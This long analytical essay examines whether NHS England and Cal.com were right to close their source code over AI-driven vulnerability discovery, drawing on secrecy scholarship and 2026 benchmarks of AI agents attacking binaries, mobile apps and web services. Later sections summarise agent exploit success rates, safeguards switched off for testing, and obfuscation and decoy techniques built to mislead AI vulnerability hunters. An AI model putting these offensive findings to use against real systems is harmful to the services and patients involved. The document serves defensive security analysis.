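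Physical locks are different because their flaws are harder to fix than software flaws. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge can help someone make a weapon but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

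Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research often resembles these cases more than it resembles software. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice to defraud a company, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and a phone company might have to monitor everyone's calls to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open research, so a finding that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

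They also rejected the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, everything gets published, so they wanted researchers to ask which policy they would choose for the whole field. This is a good rule for researchers who can influence each other, but it is less useful to a company whose rivals will ignore its example.

### Hosted software, shipped software and ciphers

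The three accounts can be compared using three examples: a service on the hospital's own servers, an app on patients' phones, and a mathematical weakness in a cipher.

Closure is most likely to help with the hosted service. In Anderson's model, closing its code slows outsiders but not the staff, so if few outsiders were testing the service, the result is close to the best case in the table. Swire's conditions are more mixed, because attackers can probe the service repeatedly, but the hospital can watch for them, block them and change its defences overnight. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, flaws in the service are unusually easy to fix, because one patch on the server protects every patient at once. A flaw can then be published safely soon after the patch. Publishing it earlier would add little protection, because only the hospital needs to know about it before then.

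Secrecy achieves much less for the phone app. Anyone can download the binary and attack a private copy as often as they like, and Swire thought hiding worked worst in that situation. Anderson cited an estimate that flaws in mature software are three to five times harder to find without the source code. He argued that even if they were a hundred times harder to find, tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do more effective testing than a few dozen employees. Shevlane and Dafoe would favour publishing a flaw in the app once a patch exists, provided most phones install the patch automatically.

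Anderson's result depends on averages over many flaws, so it doesn't cover a cipher, which may have only one flaw that matters. Swire wanted cipher designs to be public, as Kerckhoffs's rule allows, because attackers can work on an intercepted message for as long as they like. But he made an exception, now topical, for the case where mathematicians find a way to break RSA. Attackers would then gain the advantage, he wrote in 2001, and secrecy would become more important, because revealing a flaw helps nobody if defenders can't improve the system.

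Defenders can now switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing the method of attack. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, this favours withholding the method, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, for as long as most attackers could use it but not discover it themselves.

### Why opening a model is different

Many people defend open AI models with the arguments used to defend open software. An AI model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A developer can publish the weights, the training data, the training code, or all three. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examined models whose developers publish all three, and found that they lack several of the properties that make open software safer.

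The most important difference between software and AI models is that people know how to repair software. A flaw in a booking service may need only a line or two of new code, but nobody knows which numbers in a model to change to stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. Developers can train the model a little further to refuse, but this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the problem. Training a new model from scratch is more dependable, but it costs too much to do after every discovery, and the new model may still give dangerous answers.

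This violates Anderson's assumption that somebody fixes each flaw as soon as it is found. In the worked example, the danger fell because defenders removed flaws faster after they got the new tools. If they could find flaws but not remove them, the rate would stay at 0.01 however long they searched, while openness would still speed up the attackers.

Patches also depend on people wanting them. A hospital installs a patch because its own patients are at risk. Someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version, and the victims may never have used the model. The developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. Zingg and colleagues concluded that before releasing a model's weights, a developer should test the model on the assumption that people will tamper with it, since removing its safety training takes few resources once the weights are public.

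Outside scrutiny is weaker as well. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read the booking service's code and see that a check is missing, and the training data is too large to inspect closely. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the published data produced the published weights. With software, they can often recompile the source code and compare the result bit by bit with the official binary. But training the same model twice usually gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to try. Researchers have found ways to verify the training of small models, but not yet of the largest ones.

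These differences weaken the case for publishing a model's weights, but not the case for publishing a booking service's code. They also don't apply equally to every part of a model. The programs that prepare the data and run the training are ordinary software, which people can read and patch. Some models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have had malicious code in their loading scripts, which outsiders can catch when the scripts are public. Zingg and colleagues recommended deciding separately whether to publish the weights, the data and the training code, and expected the right answers to change as tools for analysing and repairing models improve.

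## Why institutions reach for secrecy

NHS England and Cal.com both said they closed their code because of AI. Some critics think the causes were mostly internal. They argue that officials and managers have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, and that a frightening announcement gives them an opportunity to act on those reasons. This idea is much older than AI, but most of the writing on it is about ministries and spy agencies, so it may not explain why a health service or a small software company would close its code.

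### Officials and their secrets

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why institutions keep secrets in *Economy and Society* (1922). He used "bureaucracy" to mean an organisation run by trained officials who follow written rules and keep files, and he thought both states and large companies had them. Officials know far more about their work than the minister they serve, and Weber argued that they increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Secrecy also shields them from criticism and weakens parliament's power over them by keeping it badly informed.

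Weber accepted that some secrets serve a purpose, such as hiding military plans from a hostile state or business plans from a competitor. But he thought officials defended secrecy far beyond such cases, and he called the "office secret" the "specific invention of bureaucracy". He also observed that any conflict with outsiders tends to strengthen whoever is in charge. The presence of a real attacker therefore doesn't establish why an institution chose secrecy, because it also helps managers defend secrecy they wanted anyway.

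Weber noted that a company loses money when it miscalculates, and may even fail, while an official usually suffers nothing for an error in government statistics. Cal.com loses money if customers leave because they can no longer inspect its code, but nobody at NHS England has to pay for the work if another health body spends months rewriting a tool that NHS England has hidden.

In 1997 a US commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described secrecy as a form of regulation. Moynihan drew on Weber to explain the idea to a Senate committee (*Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, 1997). Secrecy regulates what citizens may know, whereas ordinary regulations govern how they behave. US agencies have had to publish ordinary regulations since the 1930s, but secrecy rules can go unpublished, and citizens can't object to a rule they have never heard of. SDLC-8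 was unpublished at first, since NHS England sent it only to staff and the public learned of it from leaks. People who had used a public repository could see that it was gone, but they have no way of noticing new code that a team would have published under the old rule.

The Moynihan Commission wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) that officials tend to err on the side of secrecy and have few incentives to release records later. The US government still held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old. Some were still sensitive, but agencies always had something more urgent to do than review the rest. An NHS team that wants to reopen a tool for managing clinic times similarly has little incentive to do so, because it has to make a case to the Engineering Board and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

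Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, sorted official secrets by purpose in *Secrecy and Accountability in U.S. Intelligence* (1996). Genuine national security secrecy protects information whose release could do identifiable damage, such as the design of a weapon. Political secrecy is a deliberate abuse, as when the CIA classified its experiments on people who did not know they were subjects. Bureaucratic secrecy, which Aftergood thought accounted for most classified records, is an organisation's ordinary habit of controlling what outsiders learn about it. His example was the CIA's refusal to release intelligence budgets going back to 1947, although other agencies had already declassified much of the information.

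Aftergood called secrecy in US intelligence "a largely mindless reflex", which is close to what critics say about NHS England. He was a campaigner who sued the CIA for its budget figures, but the government's own appeals panel often agreed that agencies kept too much secret. His *Making Sense of Government Information Restrictions* (2002) reports that the panel ruled against its member agencies in 80% of the cases it considered. People probably appeal against the least convincing refusals, so a much smaller share of all secrets may be needless.

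### Who gets the blame

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that officials in US agencies risked punishment for sharing information but could expect "few rewards" (quoted in Aftergood, 2013, *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*). A hospital manager deciding whether to publish code faces much the same incentives. Journalists will ask who published the code if criminals use it to steal patients' records, but if keeping it secret makes ten other hospitals write the same tool again, nobody will trace the duplicated work back to the manager.

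The earlier example of a £50 million breach shows how much this could matter. Closure, at £25,000 a week, was worthwhile when *h*, the extra weekly chance of a breach from public code, was above one in 2,000. Now suppose that the manager personally feels a tenth of the harm from a breach, because of the blame, but only a hundredth of the cost of closure, because most of it falls on other people. For the manager, closure is worthwhile when

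*h* × £5 million > £250,

that is, when *h* is above one in 20,000.

The manager closes the code for selfish reasons, which is still the right decision if the true figure is one in 1,000 but the wrong one if it is one in 10,000. The incentive leads to a bad decision only when the risk lies between the two thresholds, and nobody has measured *h* well enough to tell whether it does.

These incentives can't be the whole explanation, because managers throughout the public sector face them and few are known to have closed their code after April. NHS staff had also published thousands of repositories, and the officials who told departments to stay open work for a bureaucracy too. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (1999), Aftergood's review of a book by Moynihan, describes a similar pattern in the United States. Government agencies had declassified 400 million pages in two years, mostly on the executive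 branch's initiative, while much of the opposition came from Congress.

### Quick closure and slow repair

An institution can close a repository in minutes, without the money and staff needed to repair an old service. *Information Age Insecurity*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, describes a similar temptation toward secrecy in the mid-1990s, when several investigations found that hackers and foreign governments could easily attack US government computers. The publicity led some members of Congress to suggest classifying sensitive data that had not been secret.

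The Commission objected that this would address "the symptoms rather than the causes". The government would have to pay to protect potentially millions more documents, and its computers would be no more secure. The Commission wanted the government to improve computer security, but few people were available to do it. The laboratory responsible for protecting the government's unclassified systems had 25 staff and a budget of $4 million. Agencies often cut security spending first, even though security took 5% to 10% of a project's budget if they planned for it and could take 25% if they waited until something went wrong. An institution that has neglected security therefore faces the highest costs when it is most alarmed, and secrecy seems less expensive than fixing its systems.

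NHS England had a better argument than those members of Congress in one respect, because hiding source code may delay an attack, whereas most of the government's sensitive documents probably revealed nothing about how to break into its computers. Still, neither step fixes the underlying weakness.

Briefings may make closure, the quick option, more attractive because an attack is easier to describe vividly than defence, which consists largely of keeping inventories and installing patches. Kimmich and John, who expected one-sided briefings to cause more closures, wrote in their guest post for OpenSSF that "Closure feels decisive". They also reported Terence Eden's view that managers without technical training had overreacted to a threat briefing. Eden's view is plausible, but the briefing is not public. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, one of the researchers who warned NHS England, did not support the closure.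 If he told NHS England this, its managers had heard the case against closure before they acted.

### A reason that is hard to challenge

A famous announcement also gives managers a respectable reason for a decision they may want to make on other grounds. The political scientist David Gibbs (1995) described earlier research on how officials argue with each other. They may want to protect their own department, but they present their case in terms of the national interest because they are expected to. A manager who cites Mythos is harder to argue with than one who says that the hospital can't afford to maintain its public code, which invites questions about the budget. This was especially true in April 2026, when few people outside Project Glasswing could test the model.

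Vague rules make such reasons even harder to dispute. US officials can classify information if they reasonably expect its release to damage national security. They must be able to describe the damage, but Aftergood pointed out that they don't have to describe it. President Nixon's 1972 order gave examples of damage that would justify the "Top Secret" label, such as armed hostilities against the United States. Later presidents' orders were less specific, and a 2008 study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found no common understanding of what "damage" meant. SDLC-8 was similarly vague, since it named no attacker and no harm to patients.

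A dispute over the US intelligence budget shows how long a weak reason for secrecy can last. The government published the total in 1997 and 1998. When Aftergood asked for the 1999 figures, the CIA's director, George Tenet, swore that releasing them would damage national security. He said foreign governments could compare the budget request with the previous year's spending and learn whether the United States thought its intelligence programmes were adequate. A court accepted this, and the government did not publish the total again until 2007.

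### NHS England before Mythos

NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The official explanation was a routine clean-up, but a source told Digital Health News about a lack of maintenance capacity and also cited security concerns.

If the source was right, NHS England was already becoming less committed to open code, and Mythos explains the timing of the closure better than the motive. But the source was anonymous, and the removal of the advice to publish code may have been routine cleanup of outdated pages. Removing that advice is also a much smaller step than making hundreds of repositories private, and there is no public evidence that NHS England was planning the larger step in December. A security concern that predated Mythos could still have been about AI, since models could already find some software flaws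 in 2025.

Gibbs's article suggests another way to test the motive. It compares what we would expect to see under three explanations of government secrecy. Officials who fear a foreign enemy have no reason to hide what the enemy already knows. Officials following routine will classify a lot of mundane material because the rules require it. Officials who want to mislead their own public will hide whatever is most embarrassing, and keep it hidden for a long time.

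Routine seems the most likely explanation for NHS England's closure of its repositories. One rule covered every repository, including many that insiders thought harmless, and other people already had copies of the code. There is no sign that NHS England singled out embarrassing projects. Fear of attackers could also explain the closure, because a private repository hides future changes and the rule also covered code that nobody outside had seen. Gibbs warned that the three explanations overlap.

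### What Cal.com had already hidden

Cal.com had rewritten the most sensitive parts of its private production code before it announced that it was going closed source. In *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, Rudra (2026) wondered "whether AI was the catalyst or the perfect scapegoat".

If attackers could not see the rewritten parts before April, closing the main repository hid less from them than the announcement implied. If Cal.com began the rewrite long before the announcement, for commercial reasons, AI may have been only the public explanation for closing the code, but if it began shortly before, the company may have been preparing to close its code because of the threat from AI.

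The contents of Cal.diy, the version that remains open, give some support to the commercial explanation. According to Rudra, it includes basic scheduling and links to calendars and video calls. It leaves out team and organisation tools, automated workflows, a statistics dashboard, and single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their employer's account. Its documentation recommends it only for personal use and directs businesses to the paid product. The omitted features match what businesses pay for more closely than what an attacker would want to study. For example, Cal.diy includes the sensitive code that connects to people's calendars but omits the statistics dashboard, which seems less sensitive.

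A company that wants to hide its production code has to leave something out of the free version, and it would naturally start with the features that earn money. Discourse also suspected a commercial motive, but the flaws Strix had reported were a real security problem. Cal.com may have found that closing the code suited both its security and its revenue.

### Whether developers' publicity feeds closure

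Anthropic's publicity reached both institutions, since SDLC-8 named Mythos and Cal.com's Bailey Pumfleet cited the 27-year-old flaw. Rudra pointed out that OpenBSD's developers had since fixed it. The example shows that AI can find old flaws in public code and that an open project can repair them.

There is also good evidence that the closures were more than a response to hype. NHS England had reportedly received warnings of actual vulnerabilities, and the AI Security Institute had tested the model independently. Anthropic's announcement also included an offer of help to defenders, and most institutions that could read it kept their code public.

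Publicity probably affected when the two institutions acted and how they explained themselves, but whether they would have closed their code without it is less clear. Even accurate publicity can lead to a poor response. The investigators of the 1990s were right that government computers were vulnerable, but the Moynihan Commission still thought classifying more documents was the wrong remedy. Critics of the NHS closure therefore don't need to show that Anthropic exaggerated.

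### A mixed motive can still lead to the right decision

Explaining why managers closed the code, however, does not settle whether they should have. A hospital manager who closes a repository to avoid blame still protects patients if a criminal was about to find the missing security check. A quick decision is not necessarily thoughtless, either. Someone who smells gas has good reason to leave the building before finding the leak, even if they are also glad of a break from work.

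Aftergood accepted part of this argument in his 2002 article. After the attacks of 11 September, US agencies removed thousands of pages from their websites, and the government ordered libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about the country's water resources. Aftergood thought some of the restrictions were "knee-jerk", but he understood why officials had quickly imposed temporary controls when they didn't know what was dangerous. He objected to keeping such controls for long without defining "sensitive", because an agency could then use the word to hide a controversial programme or avoid questions from Congress.

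The reasons that NHS England's anonymous source gave may be better than the official one, since an organisation that can't maintain its software has a stronger case for closing it than one that is only worried about a new model. But if lack of staff was the real reason, NHS England would need a different plan for reopening the code. It could finish its assessment of AI models, find the risk manageable, and still be unable to reopen the code safely because it lacked the programmers to maintain it.

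## Whether closure denies an AI attacker anything

Closing NHS England's repositories protects patients only if attackers do worse without the source code. Anderson's model left open how much worse. In 2026 several research teams measured parts of this handicap using AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps by themselves. The handicap depends heavily on what the attacker still has. Someone with a compiled copy of the program is in a much better position than someone who can only send requests to a website.

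### Attacking compiled software

A company that sells software can keep its source code private, but its customers still receive the binary. Compiling a program strips out the programmers' comments and the names they gave things, so an attacker has to reconstruct what the program does. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this. They took 100 real flaws from 53 widely used open-source projects and compiled each program twice, once with the flaw and once with the patch. The agents received both binaries, some analysis tools and access to a machine running the flawed version, but no source code or description of the flaw.

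To show that it had found the flaw, the agent had to produce an input that made the unpatched version fail but not the patched one. To show that it could exploit the program, it had to break into the running copy and read a secret file. The researchers checked the logs by hand and gave no credit to agents that reached the file by a shortcut.

| Agent | Found the flaw | Broke in | Average cost per task |
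|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 |

Hiding the source code therefore did little to stop the best agents from finding flaws in these programs. Breaking in was much harder, which matters to a hospital because an attacker who can only crash an app can't steal records that way. But an attacker can try again. When the researchers ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks, it broke in on 11.7% of attempts but succeeded at least once on 25% of the tasks.

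The patched binary also helped. On 20 tasks, it raised the share of flaws Codex found from 55% to 90% and the share of programs it broke into from 10% to 25%. The second increase, from two programs to five, could be luck. The logs are better evidence. In 17 of the 26 successful break-ins by all the agents, the agent found the flaw it used through differences between the two versions. Carlini and colleagues had called a patch a roadmap to the bug, and this seems to be true of compiled patches too.

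Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had broken into, adding standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. Codex still found 15 of the flaws but broke into only two programs. The fall from 20 to two exaggerates the protections' effect, because Codex often failed to repeat its successes. Judging by the three-attempt test, Codex repeated a successful break-in in only about two of every seven further attempts, so rerunning the 20 tasks without added protections would have produced about six successes. Two is still fewer than six, but the sample is small, and the researchers warned that other failures also affected the result. If the protections do work, they do so without hiding anything from outside reviewers.

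CyberBinGym may overstate how well agents would do against code that has always been private. Every program came from an open-source project, so the models may have been trained on its source code. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had memorized particular flaws, but general familiarity with a program would help an agent reconstruct it. The researchers also switched off the models' safeguards.

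Microsoft Windows is a better test of closed software. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that AI agents found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows components. So far, 23 have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the finders have earned $203,000 in rewards. The agents found these flaws even though Windows had been closed source for decades, but they might have found more with access to the source code.

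The quality of an attacker's tools may matter more than access to the source code. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system built to find one class of memory error in binaries, and compares it with general agents on the same 20 flaws. Claude Code found seven with the source code, and five when it worked from binaries with extra instructions for the task. The specialised system found 18 without the source code. However, its designers chose the test and compiled the programs in a way that preserved more of their structure than a commercial release usually would.

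### The same agents with and without source code

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It tested five AI agents on attacking 13 Android apps and the servers behind them. In half the tests, the agent had only the app as users download it, with its code scrambled to make it harder to read. In the other half, the agent also had the source code. Each agent had two attempts of up to two hours, and succeeded if either attempt broke one of the app's security rules, such as the rule that one user may not read another's files.

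| Measure | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks from another app on the victim's phone | 26 of 65 | 27 of 65 |
| Successful attacks through the server | 10 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| All successful attacks | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |
| Different flaws used | 12 | 17 |

Source code made almost no difference to attacks on the phone, where the agent could take the app apart anyway. It made more difference to attacks on the server. Without the source code, all five agents succeeded against the same two apps out of 12 (the thirteenth has no server). With it, at least one agent succeeded against five of the 12 apps.

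The difference is substantial, but Zhang and colleagues warned against treating it as the effect of source code alone. The agents with source code also had unrestricted internet access, and one of the three extra apps was compromised through a flaw that had been public since 2023, so an agent might have looked it up. All 13 apps are open source, so the agents without the code may have remembered some of it. The researchers also describe the code as matching the Android app, so it may not have included the server code, which is what a company like Cal.com wants to hide.

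The number of different flaws rose more than the number of successes. This matters more to a defender, who has to fix every flaw, than to a thief, who needs only one.

*Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting*, published by Aikido, a company that sells AI security testing, gives a much larger estimate. It reports that, across more than 1,000 tests, those with access to the code found seven times as many serious flaws and needed about half as many agent runs per flaw (15 instead of 31). If an attacker gained as much from source code, closing it would be well worth considering. But Aikido was trying to persuade customers to share their code, and customers who share it may have larger or weaker systems than those who don't. Neither problem necessarily explains a sevenfold difference.

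Academic tests on websites have often changed too much at once to settle whether withholding source code hinders an AI attacker. *AXE* (2026), for example, compares agents that have source code with agents that don't, but the first group also gets a report on what kind of flaw to expect and where.

### Making code harder for an agent to read

A developer that has to give people its code can try to obfuscate it, which means rewriting the program so that it works as before but is harder to understand. Web companies constantly have to give out code, because a browser must download an interactive page's code, usually JavaScript, to display the page.

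Obfuscating code has had mixed results against AI. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested 19 obfuscation techniques on 15 language models and two coding agents. Obfuscation often made flaws harder to find, but sometimes made them easier to find because it removed names and comments that had misled the model. In April 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* still predicted that agents would probably fail on obfuscated binaries. In MobileCybench, agents that worked on obfuscated apps without source code succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

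Newer methods target the way agents reason. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one AI system to search for harmless code changes that misled another. They turned the successful changes into general rules and applied them to 40 real JavaScript applications. Four agents then found 52% to 61% fewer flaws. Claude Code found every flaw in the original programs and 45% of them in the rewritten ones. The rewritten programs passed all their tests and took 11% longer to run.

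This is good evidence that a developer can make an agent's work harder, but the method depends on the attacker having no copy of the original. It could protect the browser code of a new service, though it would do little for a project that had been public for years, because an attacker could analyse an old copy.

Another approach leaves the real code readable and adds decoys, pieces of code that look dangerous but that no input can reach. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that agents need about 11 times as much effort to check a possible flaw as to suspect one, so they added decoys to 33 open-source projects. With the same budget, five models found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws. In a test where the researchers warned the agent about decoys, it still found 37% fewer.

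A hospital could use decoys without closing any of its code. But decoys would also waste friendly researchers' time, and somebody would have to maintain code written only to mislead. Like the rewritten JavaScript, decoys leave every real flaw in place, so a patient attacker with a bigger budget may still find one.

### Services that never hand over their program

CyberBinGym tests agents on software that people can download, but much of the software Cal.com and the NHS run stays on a server. When a patient books an appointment on a hospital's website, the browser receives the server's response but not the program that produced it. If that program's source code is also private, attackers have no binary to take apart, no copy of their own to crash thousands of times, and no patched version to compare with the old one. Agents used all of these in CyberBinGym, so their 88% success rate in finding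 flaws is weak evidence of how they would do against a hosted service.

The booking service has several parts, and closing its repository protects them unequally.

| Part of the service | What closure hides | What an attacker can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Source code, comments and history of changes | The binary and every update |
| Web page | The programmers' readable version | The JavaScript that the browser runs |
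| Server program | The whole program | The server's answers to requests |
| Open-source login library | The fact that the service uses it | All of the library's source code |

The third row is the best case for closure. It helps Cal.com more than NHS England, because Cal.com may never have published its rewritten server code.

Attackers without source code can still learn a good deal from a server's answers. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five realistic web applications containing 118 flaws and let AI models attack them with ordinary user accounts but no source code. The leading general models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% when they also had professional testing tools. Agents given a systematic procedure for each type of flaw found more than half of the flaws of a given type. The researchers were promoting their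 own specialised models, but they also ran the procedure with other companies' models.

Even 4% to 8% of the flaws amounts to between five and nine across five applications, and an attacker may need only one. These applications had unusually many flaws, but a better-built service might have three. If an agent has the same independent 6% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 17% of the time. This rises to 39% if the chance is 15%, and to 88% if it is 50%. Closing the code of a hosted service may therefore protect it well against a careless attacker but poorly against one with a good method.

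Other tests of attacks from outside also found moderate success rates, and models have improved since. In January, *PenForge* (2026) reported that agents exploited 12 of 40 real flaws in web applications within five attempts, without any description of the flaws. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* describes later tests on 54 web targets, in which the best freely downloadable models did nearly as well as the leading closed ones. Attackers who have to work from outside therefore don't seem to need a restricted model.

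How much closure denies an attacker also depends on the type of flaw. Having the source code would save an attacker only a little time in finding the booking service's missing check. A flaw that appears only when two rare conditions coincide could take years to find from outside, but an agent reading the code might find it in minutes. CyberBinGym covers only errors in how programs handle memory, so it doesn't measure either case.

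Shared components weaken the protection further, because the hospital's server probably runs dozens of open-source libraries that stay public even if the hospital closes its own code. An attacker can find a flaw in one of them and then try it on every service that might use that library. Without the hospital's repository, the attacker has to guess which libraries the service runs, but popular ones are easy to guess, and the service's web pages or error messages may reveal which ones it uses. Some of the flaws that Vlad-Stefan Harbuz reported to NHS England may have been in such libraries.

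Closure can therefore remove, at most, the share of risk that comes from an institution's own server code. Nobody has published that share for the NHS. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* says that source code usually gives attackers only a small advantage. MobileCybench's overall result fits that view, but Aikido's does not. Neither study measured the case that matters most to a hosted service.

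### Whether defenders can use the delay

Defenders might hope to use the time gained from a closure to have AI find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested seven AI systems on both attack and repair. The five test programs had flaws with no published description or fix, including some the researchers had reported privately that were still unpatched. Because the models could not have learned the answers in training, the test is a better guide than most benchmarks to how AI would handle a hospital's own code.

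Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The systems did better at repair on two of the programs and better at attack on the other three. On one program they averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair, and on two others they scored 0 for repair. The attack and repair scores aren't strictly comparable, since a repair also had to keep the program working. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the programs aren't a representative sample.

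A patch that stops one exploit may not stop others. The study covered 524 cases in which a defending agent was at work and the original exploit no longer succeeded. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, about 18%. A hospital that closes its code, lets an AI system add the missing check and reopens the repository a month later could still be exposed. Its programmers would need to test the patch against new attacks as well as the one that prompted it.

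Telling an agent where in the source code to look raised its repair score on three of the five programs. The hospital's staff keep the source code during a closure, so they can give an agent this help, and they may learn where to look from an outside researcher's report. None of these tests compared attackers with and without source code, but they suggest that some of the flaws will often remain when a short closure ends.

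### Copies that outlive a closure

NHS England was closing code that it had already published. The government's guidance warns that people often copy popular repositories and that researchers or attackers may already have copied obscure ones. On GitHub, anyone can make a *fork*, a linked copy under their own account. Existing public forks stay public when the owner makes the original private. Other services keep *mirrors*, copies that update automatically. NHS England couldn't remove any of these copies by making its own repositories private.

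Terence Eden has a backup of the NHS code, and List's archive shows that people can recover government code long after a department deletes it.

AI models may have learned from NHS repositories before May 2026, because developers train them on large amounts of public code. A model probably couldn't reproduce an obscure clinic tool line by line, but it might recognise how the NHS usually organises a login system.

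An old copy loses its value faster when the real code changes faster. Suppose the booking service's team rewrites 2% of its code every month. After a year about 78% of the copy still matches the running service, and after five years about 30% does. If the team has disbanded and nobody changes the code, the copy stays accurate for as long as the service runs. Closure therefore protects neglected services least, and their flaws are also the least likely to get patched.

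Flaws can last a long time. Anthropic's best-known example had survived in OpenBSD for 27 years, and Ablon and Bogart estimated that the publicly unknown flaws in their collection lasted 6.9 years on average after somebody first found them. Their collection consisted of flaws that could be exploited, and AI may now shorten that time. Even so, a closure of a few months would leave most old flaws visible in old copies of the code.

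Closing a repository does hide new code, because a copy made in May 2026 contains nothing that programmers wrote in June. New code tends to have the most flaws, so an active team that closes its repository hides some of its riskiest code almost at once. NHS England's policy covered both old and new code, and most of its protection probably came from the part covering new code, which attracted less attention.

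### Maps withdrawn after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed maps and other geographical data from their websites because terrorists might use them to plan attacks on places such as power stations and dams. Two federal mapping agencies asked RAND to assess the danger of leaving such data public, and Baker, Lachman and colleagues published the results in *Mapping the Risks* (2004).

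They began with what an attacker would need to know to choose a target and plan an attack. They then surveyed 465 federal programmes and identified 629 public datasets that might describe important sites. For these datasets, they asked whether the information would help an attacker and whether the attacker could get it elsewhere. To answer the second question, they sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities.

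At most 37 of the datasets, fewer than 6%, seemed potentially useful to an attacker. At most six, fewer than 1%, seemed both useful and hard to replace, and the researchers found none that an attacker needed. Terrorists could often learn more by visiting a site or reading a trade journal than by downloading a federal map. Withdrawing all the datasets would have deprived planners and emergency services of hundreds of them, while denying an attacker at most six that were useful and hard to replace.

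Those percentages don't apply to the NHS, because source code may contain the weakness itself, while a map of a dam only shows an attacker where it is. Chris Nesbitt-Smith's scan found problems in two-thirds of the government codebases it covered, so the share that could help an attacker may be far above 6%. Companies and local authorities also publish maps independently, but no one else publishes the code of a hospital's booking service. Judging datasets one at a time can also miss what they reveal in combination, which was part of NHS England's stated worry.

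The two questions still work for code. A repository of clinic leaflets fails the first because it wouldn't help anyone break in. An open-source login library fails the second because its code is already widely available. Old server code may pass the first but fail the second if copies are easy to find. Unpublished code for a live service could pass both. NHS England hasn't published how many of its repositories fall into each group, although its staff could count them without revealing any flaws.

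### An experiment that would settle the question

There is still no fair comparison of attacks on hosted services with and without the source code. Researchers would need services whose code has never been public, so that no model could have learned it. They would run the same agent against each service with the same budget and internet access, giving it no source code in some runs, a two-year-old copy in others and the current code in the rest, and record how long it took to reach private data. Repeating the runs with a security team watching the service would test the old argument that secrecy forces attackers to act in ways defenders can detect.

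The size of the experiment depends on how much source code helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as MobileCybench's, 28.8% against 32.8%, researchers would need about 2,100 independent tests in each group, compared with MobileCybench's 125. But if source code raises an attacker's success rate sevenfold, as Aikido's figures might suggest, say from 5% to 35%, about 30 tests in each group would be enough. At CyberBinGym's prices, the computing for this smaller experiment would cost less than $2,500.

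If closure had a large benefit, an institution that already has private code and permission to attack its own systems, as NHS England does, could therefore demonstrate it cheaply. NHS England would need to set up isolated copies of its services with invented patient records, which would probably cost much more than the computing, but it could then publish the attacks' success rates without revealing the flaws.

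## What outside scrutiny loses and for how long

NHS England described its closure of public code in May 2026 as temporary, but six months later the amount of missing code was still growing. In November the free-software charity FSFE counted at least 152 repositories that had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September. Näder, who published the count, estimated that roughly a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May.

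### What the count measures

The count comes from a list kept by Jonty, who is known for the technology festival Electromagnetic Field. He records repositories that disappear from any part of the UK government and, according to List, keeps copies of them. FSFE campaigns for public code, but anyone can check the total by visiting the old addresses to see whether the code is still there.

It is harder to tell why the code has gone, because an address stops working whether the owner makes the repository private, deletes it or moves it to another hosting service. The count is good evidence that outsiders have lost easy access to the code, but weaker evidence that fear of AI prompted each removal.

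If the 152 are part of the third that has gone since May, the four organisations must have started with at least 456 repositories. The independent inventory *NHS England* lists 1,287 repositories, 371 of them active, under nine GitHub accounts. A third of 1,287 is about 430, so OpenSSF's upper figure of over 850 closures in May looks too high, unless it included repositories that were only due to close or that belonged to other NHS bodies.

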